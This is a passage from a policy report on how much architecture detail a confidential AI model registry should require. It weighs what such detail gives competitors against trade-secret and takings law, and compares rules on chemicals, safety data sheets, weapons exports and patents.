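More recent statements from AI companies concern far larger models but give less detail. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, and that the total computing used in training has become a poor guide to a model's ability. Algorithmic progress includes better training methods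 as well as better network design, so readers can't tell from this statement how much of the growth came from architecture.

Some of the published figures suggest that training explains much of the difference in performance between models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, so lower is better. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss (0.904), and o3's was only slightly lower (0.902). Yet on an index that combines many tests, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 and scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A better architecture would normally lower the loss, so architecture probably explains little of these differences in score.

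Design may have become more important since 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). We can't tell from a loss curve whether the cause is a new architecture, better data or larger models. If it is a new architecture, studies of public methods up to 2025 would underestimate how much a description could give away now.

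### AI agents that rebuild research

All of this assumes that a competitor needs people to turn a description into a working network. AI agents can increasingly do that work, which might make even a short description more useful.

OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, tests whether an agent can reproduce a machine-learning paper without seeing its authors' code. It covers 20 papers, divided into 8,316 separate requirements. The best agent at the time met 21% of them. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were working towards PhDs scored about 41% after 48 hours, while the best agent scored about 27%. Those agents are now far out of date, so the scores are mainly a starting point. The agents also worked from entire papers, with equations, settings and results, which contain much more than even the best registry entry.

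The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) reports later estimates from OpenAI's own research. In October 2026, the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

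AI agents' success rate depends heavily on the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. That weakness matters for copying a design like latent attention, which saves memory only if the code that runs it is good. Hugging Face's "naive" version shows that such code can be correct but inefficient.

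Agents also still need direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months. In November, OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement.

Still, agents probably reduce the amount of detail a competitor needs to copy a model, at least for single features. If latent attention were still secret, a competitor who read only that V3 "compresses the record of earlier tokens to save memory" would have to work out how far to compress the record and how to handle token positions. A team of people might try a few versions, while agents could write and test dozens on a small model. An official would therefore be wrong to consider the line harmless because it contains no numbers. This is an inference, since neither PaperBench nor OpenAI's figures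 measure success from descriptions this short. A direct test would give separate groups of agents a 20-word description, the registry entry or the full configuration of an unpublished design, and compare how well each group rebuilds it.

Agents help much less with copying a whole model. They can't supply the chips for a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. A competitor would also have to find or make its own training data.

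Agents may also make secrets less valuable by finding the same ideas independently. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, as The Rundown AI reports. If agents at several companies can find an improvement within months, revealing it in a registry entry saves competitors less time.

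### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. This requires access to the answers but no facts about the architecture.

DeepSeek showed that much of R1's skill at mathematics could carry over to models with very different designs. It trained six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on examples from R1's own training, most of them reasoning that DeepSeek's models had generated. The Qwen and Llama models are ordinary transformers, without the experts or latent attention that R1 uses. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning.

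DeepSeek had unlimited access to R1's full reasoning. A competitor studying a closed model would have to pay for its answers, might see only a summary of the reasoning, and could lose its account if the developer noticed. Those restrictions protect a model against distillation, and keeping its layer count secret doesn't add to that protection.

### Which registry fields would help a competitor most

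The table ranks the main technical fields in McKernon and colleagues' registry from most to least useful to a competitor that obtained an entry. The order is a judgement, because none of the studies above compares the fields directly.

| Field | Likely help | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from a standard design | Possibly a lot | An unpublished idea could save months of research; a published one adds nothing |
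| Parameters, computing and amount of data, taken together | Some | They show how the developer balances the size of a model against its data |
| General type of architecture | Little at present | Competitors know the common families, but a new one would be valuable news |
| Number and kinds of layers | Little | Competitors can find a suitable depth in their own experiments |
| Categories of training data | Little | "Text" does not reveal which text, or how the developer selected it |
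| Total computing capacity | Little | It shows what the developer can afford, not how to build the model |
| External retrieval | Very little | The idea is common, and the entry leaves out how the search works |
| Types of data taken in and produced | None | Customers can see them |

The second row is high because a few plain numbers can reveal a valuable finding. In 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat the company's own Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but had taken about the same computing to train. Gundlach and colleagues value this change in the balance between model size and data at a factor of 3.7. If DeepMind had kept the finding secret and filed only the numbers, a competitor could have worked it out by dividing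 tokens by parameters. The registry's margins of error are easily narrow enough for that.

Developers treat such figures as sensitive. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he acknowledged that the disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but thought the subject had become too important to keep secret. He gave only an upper bound, not the figure for any one model.

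The registry leaves out information that is probably more valuable than anything in the table. It does not ask for training data or its sources, partly because McKernon and colleagues regard data as a major competitive advantage, a view that Patel and Han's results support. It also does not ask for a detailed training method. Companies guard information about how they do research as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Because that evidence is secret, readers cannot tell how much of it, if any, concerned architecture.

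Developers would also have to describe how they protect their weights, data and source code against theft, and this field deserves more caution than the architecture description. An honest competitor would learn nothing from it about building a model, but a thief might learn how to get at the weights. With the weights and the code that runs them, the thief would have an identical copy of the model.

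## Is an architecture description a trade secret, and may the law demand it anyway?

The fact that a model is a transformer is almost never a trade secret, but an unpublished improvement on the transformer may well be. A government can usually demand the information even if it is a trade secret. In the United States and the EU, trade secret status mainly affects who may see the information and, in the United States, whether the government must compensate the owner for publishing it.

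### The legal tests

US federal law and California law have similar tests for a trade secret. The information must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) lists the EU's three conditions: the information is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it.

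Courts also expect a company to identify the secret. Margoni and King cite a survey of European cases in which judges routinely rejected vague claims, such as the claim that "all company information" was secret. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, requires a description precise enough to separate the secret from general knowledge in the field.

Almost any kind of information can qualify as a trade secret. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists architecture among an AI company's possible secrets, along with research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Most developers of closed models could easily show that they protect such information. For example, xAI says in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that its employees sign confidentiality terms, can open only the datasets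 they need, and take part in simulated security breaches. A dispute over disclosing an architectural detail would therefore probably depend on whether the detail is already known and whether keeping it secret gives it value.

The table applies these two questions to the main technical fields in McKernon and colleagues' registry, assuming the developer publishes neither the model's weights nor its configuration. The last column is a prediction, because a court would look at evidence about the particular model.

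| Field | Is it secret? | Does secrecy give it value? | Likely a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General type of architecture | Often not; Google has named Gemini's | Little, unless the family is new | Rarely |
| Departures from a standard design | Yes, if unpublished | Possibly a lot | Often, if unpublished |
| Number and kinds of layers | Usually | Little | Doubtful |
| External retrieval | Customers can often tell | Very little | No |
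| Types of data taken in and produced | No | None | No |
| Parameters, training computing and amount of data | Usually | Some, especially in combination | Arguable |
| Categories of training data | Often not | Little | Rarely |
| Total computing capacity | Sometimes | Little | Doubtful |
| Protection of the weights | The details are | More to a thief than to a competitor | Doubtful, but dangerous to publish |

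A model built entirely from published techniques could still contain a trade secret. xAI quotes a California federal court's view that public information can become a trade secret when a company combines it "in a novel way". The developer would have to show that its combination was new and gave it an advantage.

### Working details and general facts

A company can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" information, such as a recipe or a set of manufacturing instructions, than for a general statement (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). A competitor that obtains the instructions can follow them, but it learns much less from a general statement. In Hattingh's example, a developer with a new rule for filtering training data can say that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

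The same distinction applies to architecture. "The model compresses its record of earlier tokens" is a general fact, while the size of the compressed record and how the model handles token positions are working details. McKernon and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they ask for innovations but not for "precise configurations".

Sometimes, though, the general fact is the valuable part. In his earlier article, Hattingh imagines an efficient new safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from the basic premise alone. The basic idea of latent attention may have been similarly valuable before DeepSeek published it.

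A fact about one company's model can also be secret when rivals publish the same fact about their own. Anyone can look up that DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, but this does not reveal how many OpenAI's o3 has. Hattingh suggests that even the fact that a developer is pursuing a particular capability could be a trade secret, if the developer treats it as one and would lose a competitive advantage by revealing it.

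The hard part for the company is showing that the secrecy has value. Competitors would gain little from learning o3's layer count, but might gain much more from learning that OpenAI had dropped a technique everyone else still used.

Outside measurements can also weaken a trade secret claim. Researchers have published the exact widths of three older OpenAI models, so the company would struggle to argue that those widths are still secret. But Margoni and King argue that a developer's method would not become "readily accessible", in the words of EU law, just because outsiders could guess at it from the developer's published data summary. By the same reasoning, a layer count would remain secret if outsiders could only estimate it roughly.

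It is also uncertain whether trade-secret law protects designs that AI helps to invent. Margoni and King cite the legal scholar Aplin's view that trade-secret law presupposes information generated by humans. Human authorship is not one of the EU directive's three conditions for protection, so courts may not adopt this view. If they did, a company could lose protection for improvements that its AI agents found.

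### When a US disclosure rule takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets.

Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and the agency assured the company it would not publish them. A later law allowed publication to protect people or the environment from unreasonable risk. According to Hattingh, the Court found that publishing the earlier data would be a taking because the agency's assurances had led Monsanto to expect secrecy. It found no taking for data that Monsanto filed after the new law, when nobody had promised secrecy.

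A government that set up a confidential model registry would be making such a promise. If lawmakers later opened the entries to the public, developers could demand compensation for any trade secrets they had filed under the old terms. A drafter who might want to publish entries one day should say so from the start.

Courts distinguish two kinds of taking. In a "per se" taking, the government seizes or occupies property outright, for example to build a road across someone's land. In a regulatory taking, a rule interferes with property so much that it amounts to seizing it. To identify a regulatory taking, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978):

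- how much economic harm the rule does to the owner;
- whether the owner had invested in the reasonable expectation that the government would not interfere;
- the character of the government's action, including the public purpose it serves.

These factors can defeat a disclosure law even if the government never promised secrecy. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". Hattingh explains that the court inferred an expectation of secrecy from the long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients to themselves. In a passage that xAI quotes, the court called the economic impact "potentially tremendous" because the disclosures would make it much easier to reverse engineer the products. It wanted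 the state to show more than "a possible beneficial effect" before destroying valuable secrets.

An ingredient list reveals less than a recipe, so *Reilly* suggests that even a fairly general description can be a taking if it brings competitors close enough to the secret. A public list of a model's unpublished innovations might do that, but saying only that the model uses "a transformer architecture" would not.

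A more recent decision favours disclosure. Oregon requires drug makers to report costs, revenues and prices, and the state publishes what they report unless it is a trade secret. It may publish even trade secrets if the public interest requires it, although Inverse Condemnation, a legal blog, notes that it has never done so. A trial court held that any such publication would be a taking, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), finding that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported the industry's general challenge. Judge Bea, who disagreed with his colleagues about free speech, agreed on this point because Oregon's trade-secret law had long had a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy.

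The industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. It objected that, under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a drug maker could never bring a takings claim over its trade secrets.

The reasoning in both *Reilly* and Judge Bea's opinion depended heavily on what companies in the industry were used to. AI developers have much less history to point to than tobacco companies, so lawmakers can still shape what developers expect. A rule that covers only future models gives them fair notice. They would have a stronger claim against a rule that also covers models already on the market.

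### *xAI v. Bonta*

The leading test of these principles in AI concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. It lists twelve topics, including:

- the datasets' sources or owners, and how the data serve the system's purpose;
- the number and types of data points, with ranges allowed for datasets that change;
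- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how the developer cleaned the data, when it collected them and when it first used them;
- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data generated for the purpose.

The law covers systems released since 2022. It exempts some security, aircraft and national defence systems, but has no exemption for trade secrets. It doesn't require developers to disclose the network's design. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case from an advocacy group that supports the law, stresses that developers do not have to publish their weights, their source code or every detail of a system's architecture.

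OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries. xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, and posted a limited summary the next day. In January, it asked a federal court to suspend enforcement while the case continued.

#### xAI's claims

xAI argued that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. A developer that trains on a less obvious collection of legal documents, for example, may end up with a better legal assistant than one that uses only the courts' own websites. If competitors learned which collection it used, they would go and get it too.

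xAI claimed both kinds of taking. It argued that the law was a per se taking because the right to keep others out is what makes a trade secret property, and publication destroys that right. Alternatively, all three *Penn Central* factors favoured the company. It had begun building models in early 2023, before lawmakers introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. Disclosure would wipe out the value of its secrets. And the public would gain almost nothing, because only competitors had the expertise to use the information.

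xAI also claimed that the law forced it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and was unconstitutionally vague. The company said it could not know whether a "high-level" summary meant "100 words or 100 pages".

Hattingh, writing before the court ruled, doubted the takings claims. He knew of no company that had won a per se takings claim over trade secrets, and he thought it would be highly unusual for a summary as general as OpenAI's or Anthropic's to contain a trade secret. California could argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state, though he found this much less convincing for models that companies had released before the law existed.

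#### The ruling of March 4, 2026

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He accepted that xAI had a right to sue, because it had disclosed less than the law might require and the state had not ruled out enforcement. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, which it had to do to get an injunction.

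xAI's takings claim was too abstract. The company had acknowledged that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and it had not alleged that its datasets were unique or significantly larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. But Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes Bernal as saying that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets". xAI could still win this part of the case with more specific evidence.

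xAI's free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it helps people choose between products. Such a law must directly advance a substantial public interest and demand no more than necessary. He did not believe the summaries were useless to consumers, but he had too little evidence to decide whether California was asking for too much. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, which was not enough. On the vagueness claim, he noted that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

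#### The appeal

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. The appeal concerns only the injunction, so the rest of the case can continue whatever the judges decide.

Much of the argument is about which free-speech test applies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and asks the court to apply the more lenient test for purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures. The brief points out that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients in their trade-secret argument. But the comparison also helps xAI, because *Reilly* struck down a law about ingredients.

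### From training data to architecture

Judge Bernal's demand for specifics would also apply to a developer that refused to describe its architecture. The developer would have to explain what was unusual about its own design and how a competitor could use the information, not merely say that designs are valuable in the AI industry.

A developer could meet that demand much more easily for a configuration than for training data. Margoni and King argue that large datasets gathered from public sources are often too diffuse to be trade secrets, while the method of selecting the data is a better candidate. A configuration is compact and precise, and perhaps only people inside the company know it. The developer could show a judge the exact number of experts it chose and the experiments that led to the choice. A victory for California would therefore be weak evidence that a state could make developers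 publish their full configurations.

The public interest is also weaker for architecture. Hattingh says people might want to know about training data because it can reveal a model's biases, gaps in its knowledge, and whether the developer used personal information. A layer count reveals none of these. Researchers and companies that run models on their own machines can use a description of the design, but xAI's complaint that technical details mainly benefit competitors would be more convincing about architecture than it was about data.

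A confidential registry would be easier to defend than AB 2013. A trade secret that only a few officials know can keep its commercial value, so the economic harm would be small. Hattingh himself suggests that disclosure to regulators could meet some of the public interest in training data.

The free-speech problem would probably be smaller too. Judge Bernal distinguished between making a company inform the public and making it report to the government. Under *Stolfi*, as PhRMA describes it, a requirement to report product-specific information to the government faces only the intermediate test that he applied to AB 2013. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure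 Requirements*). Reporting the number of layers in a company's own model seems closer to the reporting the court allowed.

### Who decides what stays secret

AB 2013 gives developers no right to withhold trade secrets. Companies therefore can't use secrecy as an excuse, but the law can safely require only general information, and a company with a real secret has to go to court to protect it. For architecture, such a rule would work for the general type and the kinds of data, but would be risky for unpublished innovations.

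California's SB 53 and similar laws let the developer remove trade secrets from the safety documents it publishes. Hattingh studied the bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois as they stood in September 2025, and his main objection was that nobody had to check what developers removed. Developers had to describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as they could without giving away the secret. Outside California, the state attorney general could ask for the full text but did not have to, and the bills did not specify what should happen next. The Michigan and Illinois bills would have required a yearly outside audit, but Hattingh doubted that an auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to settle disputes over trade secrets.

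He proposes that developers send their redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could challenge the redactions after hearing from the developer. He would also forbid developers to redact information that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. He points out that federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let the government contest claims of secrecy.

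Hattingh also worries that a broad exemption will make later reform harder. If companies can withhold whatever they call a trade secret, they may come to expect this, and a future court could treat that expectation as the court in *Reilly* did.

Unchecked redaction would work especially badly for an architecture field, because a developer could lawfully remove the line on how its model departs from a standard design and leave little more than "a transformer architecture".

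The EU's AI Act instead has the developer disclose the secret to an authority that must protect it. Article 78 requires the AI Office and national authorities to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential, with exceptions taken from the EU's trade-secret directive, such as for disclosures that protect a legitimate interest. Margoni and King stress that Article 78 limits what the authorities may pass on. It does not let a developer refuse to give them information that the Act requires. Downstream providers receive less information, because the developer can protect its secrets from them.

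Margoni and King want authorities to decide whether a claim of secrecy is valid. They rely partly on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a case about a credit-scoring company that cited trade secrets when someone asked how it had used her personal data. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to give the disputed information to an authority or a court, which would weigh the two sides' interests. In *Antea Polska* (2022), a case about public contracts, the same court held that authorities must ask a bidder for reasons rather than simply accept its claim that information is secret. Even if the claim is valid, they should disclose the essential content in neutral form where possible.

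Margoni and King derive from these cases a procedure for the public summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. The developer would have to show that a particular item is a trade secret and that secrecy is necessary. The authority would give a reasoned decision, which a court could review. The developer would still have to publish an understandable general description. A public register of past decisions, with the companies' names removed, would discourage exaggerated claims and make later decisions more consistent.

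Their argument is about training data, and only part of it applies to architecture. They favour publication because people need the information to exercise other rights, as when an author wants to know whether a developer used her book. Hardly anyone needs a layer count to exercise a right. But the procedure would be useful in any architecture rule because someone other than the developer judges whether a detail is too sensitive to include, a check that McKernon and colleagues' proposal lacks. An authority could, for example, let a developer write "a new method of compressing attention" and leave out how the method works.

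### Can the authority keep the secret?

This approach depends on officials keeping the information secure, and governments sometimes fail to, as the breach at the US Office of Personnel Management showed. An official might also leave to work for a competitor. A legal duty of confidentiality lets courts punish a leak, but a trade secret stops being one once it is public. The developer might win compensation but could not regain its lead over competitors.

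One reply is that the authority need not hold the sensitive details, and under the European form it normally doesn't. Margoni and King also suggest that authorities could examine sensitive material in secure processing environments, controlled systems that EU law already uses for sharing health data. Another model is the "confidentiality club" used in trade-secret lawsuits, where only named people may see the documents and they must not disclose them.

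These precautions make the regulator's work harder. Officials who can't keep copies will struggle to compare this year's models with last year's, and Margoni and King warn that authorities may not have enough staff to review many claims. For most comparisons, however, a regulator needs only the names of the main features and the number and kinds of layers. It could store those and inspect the settings of an unpublished innovation under supervision. Someone who broke into the registry would then learn that the innovation existed but not how to build it.

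## How other rules describe a product without giving away the recipe

Regulators of chemicals, weapons and medicines have long had to separate a description of a product from the instructions for making it. Patent law, by contrast, requires inventors to give readers enough detail to make the invention. A drafter can borrow wording from all of these rules, and most have been in use long enough to show where their wording causes trouble.

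### Public names for secret chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a US chemical company can keep the exact identity of a substance secret if disclosure would probably substantially harm its competitive position, but it must supply a generic name that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can publish. EPA's *Guidance for Creating Generic Names for Confidential Chemical Substance Identity Reporting* (2018) repeats the Act's requirement that the name describe the structure "as specifically as practicable" while protecting the confidential features.

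The company starts from the full chemical name and replaces only the secret part with a broader term. One of EPA's examples is "benzenesulfonic acid, 3-amino-5-chloro-4-ethyl-", a ring of carbon atoms with an acid group and three other groups at numbered positions. If the chlorine is secret, the public name becomes "benzenesulfonic acid, 3-amino-5-halo-4-ethyl-". "Halo" covers the halogens, so a competitor knows everything except whether the atom is fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine. If four candidates are too few to protect the secret, the company can hide the ring instead, or hide several parts if it can justify doing so. EPA generally rejects trade names and names that give only a use.

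Suppose DeepSeek had kept latent attention secret. The full description would be "attention that compresses each token's keys and values into 512 numbers and stores another 64 for position". A generic name in EPA's style would be "attention with a compressed record of keys and values". The rule would not allow "proprietary attention", which describes nothing, or "memory-saving attention", which gives only a purpose. It would also exclude "a transformer with proprietary improvements".

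The comparison fails for names, because chemists have an agreed system for naming structures and agreed broader terms such as "halo", while AI developers name their inventions as they like. A regulator could ask for structural facts instead, such as what record of earlier tokens a layer keeps and how much of it the layer reads. An ordinary attention layer keeps a full record and reads all of it, while a Mamba-2 layer keeps a running summary. But V3's latent attention and one of V4-Pro's two new kinds of attention would both be described as "a compressed record, read in full". The regulator would need another term to distinguish them, and more terms with each new design.

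#### Checking the claims

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), companies claimed too much as confidential when EPA rarely checked. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential. EPA was challenging about 14 submissions a year, and companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged. Congress amended the Act in 2016 to make companies justify most claims when they make them. EPA must now review every new claim that covers a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of most others.

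Secrecy has also delayed other rules. A law passed in December 2019 added many PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, to a public list of toxic releases. Four stayed off the list because companies had claimed their identities as confidential. EPA says it made the identities public in February 2022 because at least one manufacturer had reported them without claiming secrecy. An architecture rule could likewise end protection for a feature once any developer has published it. Officials would first have to recognise that two companies' features are the same, which is much harder without agreed names.

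A company that is unsure whether a generic name is adequate can ask EPA in advance. The regulation, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Chemical identity*, lets the company propose a name that is "only as generic as necessary", and EPA has 30 days to say whether it is adequate. A similar process would suit architecture well, because the official and the developer could agree on a phrase before anything went on file.

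#### Expiry

Most TSCA secrecy claims now lapse after ten years. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) explains that a company can get up to ten more years if it shows it still needs the protection. For a chemical's identity, the ten years run from the first claim EPA approved, so a second company that makes the same substance can't start a new ten-year period. If nobody asks for an extension in time, EPA may publish the information without further notice.

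The first claims expired only in June 2026, so there is little experience to go on. EPA's first list covered claims due to expire between June 22 and July 31, and the agency updates the list every month. Expiry is useful for architecture because it makes the developer, rather than the official, defend an old secret. Ten years would be far too long, though, because a claim made in June 2016, before the transformer was introduced, would have lasted until June 2026.

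Some companies report to EPA on a chemical that they buy under a code number, without knowing what it is. Under EPA's 2023 rule, the supplier would have lost confidentiality for the chemical's identity if such a buyer failed to claim it. E&E News' *Court blocks EPA chemicals rule designed to boost transparency* reports that a federal appeals court struck down that part of the rule in December 2024 because a buyer cannot give up a secret it doesn't know. A company that adapts a closed AI model and registers the result would be in the same position, so its failure to claim confidentiality should not make the original developer's design public.

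### Ranges on workplace safety sheets

Safety data sheets tell workers what is in the hazardous products they handle. Under a 2024 rule from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a company that treats an ingredient's percentage as a trade secret must give a set range instead. The regulation, as reproduced by the safety-information company ILPI, lists 13 ranges, including 1–5%, 10–30% and 30–60%, and requires the company to use "the narrowest range possible". If the percentage is below 30% but varies too much to fit one range, the company can combine two neighbouring ranges.

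In OSHA's example, an ingredient makes up 0.9–2% of a product. The company could combine two ranges and report 0.5–5%, or report a narrower range within those bounds, such as 0.5–2%. Health professionals can get the exact figure if a patient's treatment depends on it, and OSHA can get it on request. But no one can use the trade-secret provisions to demand a secret manufacturing process.

The rule fixes the ranges because companies may otherwise choose useless ones. In OSHA's *Attachment A*, which explains the rule, a government research institute describes a safety sheet that listed an ingredient as 0.5% to 50% of the product. Industry groups objected that the set ranges were too narrow. The American Chemistry Council gave the example of a solution with one component at 95% and two others at 2% and 3%, and argued that a range of 1% to 5% would let a competitor work out the recipe with only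 a few tests.

OSHA replied that companies trading in Canada had used the same ranges since 1988, and that no commenter had produced a real case of a secret lost through them. This is fairly good evidence that the ranges protect secrets, because the objectors had a strong motive to find such a case. There is less evidence on whether the ranges tell readers enough, although a coatings trade group said its members had found them adequate for downstream users. Evidence from the US will take longer, because manufacturers there have until November 19, 2027 to update their sheets for mixtures, according to IHMM, a professional body for hazardous-materials managers.

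#### A range for the number of layers

An architecture rule could let developers report layer counts in bands, such as 41–60, 61–80 and 81–100. V3, V4-Pro and IBM's largest Granite 4.2 model, which has 64 layers, would all fall in the second band. The regulator would lose little information, since a layer count rarely identifies a model by itself. It would lose more of its ability to check a developer's honesty, because a claim of "61 to 80" is harder to disprove than a claim of 61.

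The developer would also gain less than it might expect. The rule of thumb that gave GPT-3's width from its parameters and layers still works fairly well with a band of 81–100 layers:

√(175 billion ÷ (12 × 100)) ≈ 12,100 and √(175 billion ÷ (12 × 81)) ≈ 13,400.

The true width is 12,288. GPT-3, V3 and the Granite 4.2 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters all have widths that are multiples of 128, and only ten such multiples lie between the two estimates. The band hardly hides the width because the exact parameter count is still on file. To hide it properly, the registry would also have to give the parameter count as a range, as the European form does for downstream providers.

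Ranges are more useful for settings that McKernon and colleagues would leave out. "The router picks 5 to 10 of 200 to 300 experts" would give a regulator much more information about V3 than "a few of many experts", and a competitor would still have to find the best numbers. OSHA's ranges for chemicals don't need to grow, because a percentage always runs from 0 to 100, but ranges for experts might, because a developer could build a model with ten times as many.

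### General descriptions of weapons

The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations restrict the export of "technical data", including information "required for the design, development, production" or repair of military equipment. The definition excludes "basic marketing information on function or purpose or general system descriptions". A manufacturer can therefore tell a foreign customer in general terms what a radar does and what its main parts are, but it needs authorisation to send the drawings.

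The regulations don't define "general system description". Enforcement makes clear that detailed engineering drawings don't count as one. In 2021 Honeywell agreed to a $13 million settlement with the State Department over exports that included engineering drawings showing the dimensions, shapes and layouts of parts for military aircraft and engines. Such a case gives little help in deciding whether a diagram of a system's main components, with a few of its measurements, would count.

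Exporters can ask the State Department for a written interpretation, and criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. But a company that makes a mistake in good faith can still face a civil penalty, so it makes sense for companies to say less when the rule is vague. AI developers told only to give a "general description" could likewise disclose very little and say they were being cautious.

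The phrase works better when the rule states what it excludes. An architecture rule could ask for a general description of the network's components and how they connect, without the dimensions and settings required to build it. The specimen entry for V3 would satisfy this, except that it gives the number of layers, which is arguably a dimension. The drafter should explicitly exempt the number of layers from the exclusion, which would also clear up the confusion over "precise configurations" in McKernon and colleagues' proposal.

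US export rules for civilian goods with military uses contain a narrower test. They define "required" technology as only the part "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels". An architecture rule based on the same idea would protect only the details that make a model better or cheaper than its rivals. The entry would probably include V3's 61 layers but omit the exact size of its compressed attention record. But usually only the developer knows which details give a model its advantage.

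Weapons are also easier to describe safely in one respect, because someone who reads a general description of a jet engine still needs special materials and a factory to build one. A rival AI developer already has the chips and the engineers, so it may lack only a single new idea.

### When a description teaches enough to build something

McKernon and colleagues would forbid a description "so detailed as to allow replication", and patent courts have a lot of practice in judging whether a description is that detailed. US law requires a patent to describe the invention "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms as to enable" a skilled person to make and use it. Courts allow some trial and error but not "undue experimentation". A disclosure rule could apply this test in reverse and treat an entry as too detailed if a skilled engineer could build the secret feature from it without undue experimentation.

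The usual guide to what counts as undue experimentation is *In re Wands*, a 1988 decision about antibodies for detecting hepatitis B. In it, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, listed eight factors. The table applies them to one line, "latent attention compresses the record of earlier tokens to save memory", assuming DeepSeek had never published the method.

| *Wands* factor | Applied to the line | Result |
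|---|---|---|
| Amount of experimentation needed | Engineers must find out how far to compress the record and how to handle token positions | Safe, unless AI agents make the trials cheap |
| Guidance given | One sentence and no equations | Safe |
| Working examples | None | Safe |
| Nature of the invention | Software that engineers can try on a small model | Revealing |
| Earlier knowledge | Attention and compression are both well known | Revealing |
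| Skill of the reader | Very high at a rival developer | Revealing |
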